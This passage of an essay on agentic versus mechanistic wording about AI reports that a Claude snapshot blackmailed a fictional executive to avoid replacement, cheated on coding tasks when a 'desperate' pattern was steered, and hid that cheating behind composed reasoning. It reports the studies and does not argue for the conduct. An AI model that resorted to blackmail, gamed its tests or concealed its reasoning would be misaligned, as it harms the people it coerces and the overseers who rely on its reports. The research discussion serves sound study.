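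Mechanistic wording need not be reassuring, either. Piper prefers to describe chatbots as machines for interpreting text and finding the response that their creators will approve of most. This description identifies what their training rewards without attributing wishes or feelings to them, and a reader can see how such a machine might go wrong, for example by producing false answers that look good to its makers. Piper admits that the description is less catchy and less comforting than "word guessing program".

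### Anthropic's case for some human terms

Anthropic defends human terms on different grounds, using research on its own model. The company's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises a longer paper of the same name by its researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded which patterns of internal activity went with each emotion.

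The patterns responded to more than emotional words. When the researchers changed only the number in a user's message about taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose became dangerous. The patterns also affected what the model did. On programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, the model cheated more when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and less when they strengthened "calm".

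Anthropic agrees that attributing human emotions to models can lead to misplaced trust, and says its results do not show that Claude feels anything. But it argues that if people refuse to use psychological terms for what happens inside models, they will probably miss or misunderstand important behaviour. In this usage, "desperate" names a pattern that researchers can measure and change.

The harms Anthropic has in mind come mainly from failing to understand a model. Its experiments were on Claude, so they provide no evidence about how readers judge danger. McDermott's complaint about the program loop named "UNDERSTAND" also partly applies, because the researchers could have labelled the pattern "G0034" and got the same results. But the human label helps people guess that strengthening the pattern might make the model cut corners, which nobody would guess from "G0034".

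Human terms can also make people underrate danger. When the researchers strengthened "desperate" in the model, it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Someone who judged the system as they would a colleague would be reassured by the calm prose.

### One test in three wordings

Anthropic's simulated blackmail test is a good case for comparing kinds of wording. In the June 2025 test, a model with access to a fictional company's email threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Anthropic used a version of the test again in its 2026 research, on an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This time, the emails showed that another AI system was about to replace the model. Across a set of scenarios like this one, the snapshot resorted to blackmail 22% of the time, though the released version rarely does.

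An agentic report of this result might read, "Afraid of being replaced, Claude decided to blackmail an executive to save itself." A mechanistic report might read, "A language model used to process emails generated text containing a threat, based on patterns in its training data." A behavioural report gives the conditions, the action and the rate but leaves out motive and mechanism, as in "In tests with fictional emails, the system sent a message threatening to disclose an affair in 22% of runs."

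| Wording | Predictions it lets a reader make | Unsupported beliefs it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | The threat has to do with the replacement, and without a secret to use the model may try something else | Claude fears death, and wants to survive in every conversation |
| Mechanistic | Different emails or different training would change the output | The threat was a random slip, and a program cannot work towards a result |
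| Behavioural | The same model in the same tests will send a threat about one time in five | Chatbots in ordinary use blackmail people about one time in five |

Some of the predictions a reader would naturally make from the agentic version are correct. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more frequent, and strengthening "calm" made it less frequent. Weakening "nervous" also made it more frequent, as if the model had lost its inhibitions. With "anger" turned up high, the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage, much as a furious person might. A reader who thinks of the system only as a text generator would have no reason to expect these results.

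However, the belief that the model has a lasting fear of death goes well beyond the evidence. Anthropic found that the patterns mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text at hand and do not track a mood over time. The "desperate" pattern first became active when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet, and it spiked when the model wrote its own reply. When the researchers weakened the "calm" pattern, the model wrote that its choice was "BLACKMAIL OR DEATH". A headline quoting that line would be seriously misleading if it left out that the researchers got it by changing the model's internal activity.

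The mechanistic version is accurate but incomplete. "Generated text" suggests words on a screen that somebody would have to act on, but the model was running the email account. A fuller mechanistic version could add that the system could send what it wrote, and that strengthening one internal pattern made threats more frequent while strengthening another made them rarer. That version would support most of the agentic version's predictions without human terms, but it would be longer and duller.

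The behavioural version is the only one of the three that lets a reader calculate anything. If every run has the same 22% chance of a threat and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one threat in n runs is

1 − 0.78ⁿ

which is about 53% for three runs and 92% for ten. A company that planned to run thousands of copies of such a model could learn something from this. But the rate applies to one snapshot in one set of scenarios that researchers had designed to put pressure on it, and says little about an assistant that answers ordinary mail.

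The behavioural version also doesn't help readers predict what the model would do in new situations. They can't tell from it whether the model would also threaten someone to get a bigger budget, or what it would do if the executive had no secrets. To predict this, they need a theory of why the threats occurred, and the easiest one to think of is a human motive. Piper thinks this theory usually works, and claims that the best way to predict Claude's behaviour on almost any computer task is to expect what "a very smart, very motivated human" would do.

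A commenter called this an exaggeration, because Claude could barely use software with a graphical interface and few people would let it book their holidays with a credit card. Even where Piper's rule works, it mostly concerns competence, and expecting Claude to repair a video game as a keen programmer would is different from expecting it to defend itself as a cornered employee would. A self-preservation motive also does little to explain why the same model made no such threat in 78% of runs in the same situation.

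### What a regulator can use

Besides its point about accountability, Brookings makes a practical argument against human verbs. If a government buys a system that must "see an apple", Brookings argues, the contract doesn't define failure. A useful specification gives the image conditions, the required accuracy and the tolerable error. Verbs such as "detect", "classify", "score" and "rank" suit this purpose because an inspector can test whether the system does these things, but can't test a vague claim that it understands.

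The verbs Brookings recommends work well for face-matching software but less well for a program that runs somebody's email. None of them would describe a program finding a way to prevent its own replacement. Brookings also explains that language models produce "the next most likely output or action" under their training and settings, which is close to the account Piper objects to. A lawmaker who took that explanation as complete might see no reason to ask for a test of whether a model would blackmail someone.

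Regulators can close this gap without human verbs by describing dangerous behaviour in testable terms. A rule could require developers to report how often, in specified tests, a model sends threats, switches off monitoring or continues after a stop command. Brookings itself points out that early AI researchers used "agent" as a technical term for a system that selects actions in an environment to optimise a performance measure. That definition covers a system that works around obstacles, without implying that it wants anything.

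Human comparisons are probably still hard to avoid when devising tests. It is difficult to see how anyone would think of the blackmail scenario without asking what a desperate employee might do. Researchers can use a human motive to guess where a model may go wrong, then report what it did in behavioural terms. Anthropic's research roughly did this. It started from a human emotion and measured how often a behaviour occurred, although the company kept the human word when it described the result.

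### What would confirm the worry

Researchers could test this worry by giving one group an agentic account of a real danger and another group a mechanistic account of the same danger. If the mechanistic group saw less risk, that would support the worry but not show that they underrated the danger, since the agentic group might have overrated it. To check, researchers could ask both groups questions with known answers, such as how often the model sent threats after a particular change to the test, and see which group answered more accurately.

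The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Hou and colleagues. Worry about losing control fell 0.12 points more among people who read a mechanistic text about language models than among those who read its non-mechanistic counterpart, but the difference was inconclusive. Both texts were neutral explainers, and the experiment had no mechanistic version of its packet about danger.

The explainers were also a poor test of whether "autocomplete" reassures people, because both versions gave a statistical account of how the technology works, though their verbs differed. Hou and colleagues' quiz asked readers of both versions which sentence the text had used to show how models treat letter frequencies as numerical patterns. Their instructions for counting human-like phrases listed "the model predicts the next token" as an example of wording that does not count. That is sensible for a study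 of human-like language, but it treats as neutral a phrase that Piper and Alexander consider misleading.

The Corion experiments can't show whether denying an AI's autonomy reassures people either, because they had no text that left the subject out.

### Whether the public underrates AI

There is separate evidence that people have underestimated how fast AI is improving. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

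Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026.

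Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on several other tests. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, which they underestimated by 20 percentage points. Todd likewise found that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

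In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 39% of US adults and 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff and 5% of US workers expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August, and the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now.

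Staff of an AI company are not a neutral benchmark, because many of them probably took the job expecting AI to matter a great deal, and the company's success depends on others expecting it too. They may also know more than the public, because they work with the technology all day. Until 2030, no one can tell how much of the 52-percentage-point gap is the public's error and how much is the staff's.

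Where the public has clearly been wrong about AI, it underrated progress, and people who underrate progress don't necessarily underrate danger. An Anthropic survey of 51,993 Americans, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), is more relevant to danger. The most common fear was losing jobs to AI, at 64%, and people worried about crime, surveillance and terrorism far more often than about AI acting on its own. They may underrate the risk of AI acting on its own, or they may correctly think that misuse is more likely.

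Neither Todd's scoring nor the two surveys show that mechanistic wording caused any of these views. Nobody recorded what kind of wording the respondents had read, and much of the coverage they could have seen describes AI as thinking, deciding and lying. Superforecasters and professional AI researchers also expected too little, and they presumably didn't get their ideas from headlines that describe AI as autocomplete.

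The surveys point more towards experience with AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Both groups link AI's effect on their own job to unemployment in much the same way, which suggests that they differ mainly in what they have seen AI do. Piper also has the impression that how seriously people take AI depends above all on whether they have had to use it in their work. If so, people may call AI "autocomplete" because they have never seen it do anything difficult, and the word would be as much a result of their low opinion of AI as a cause.
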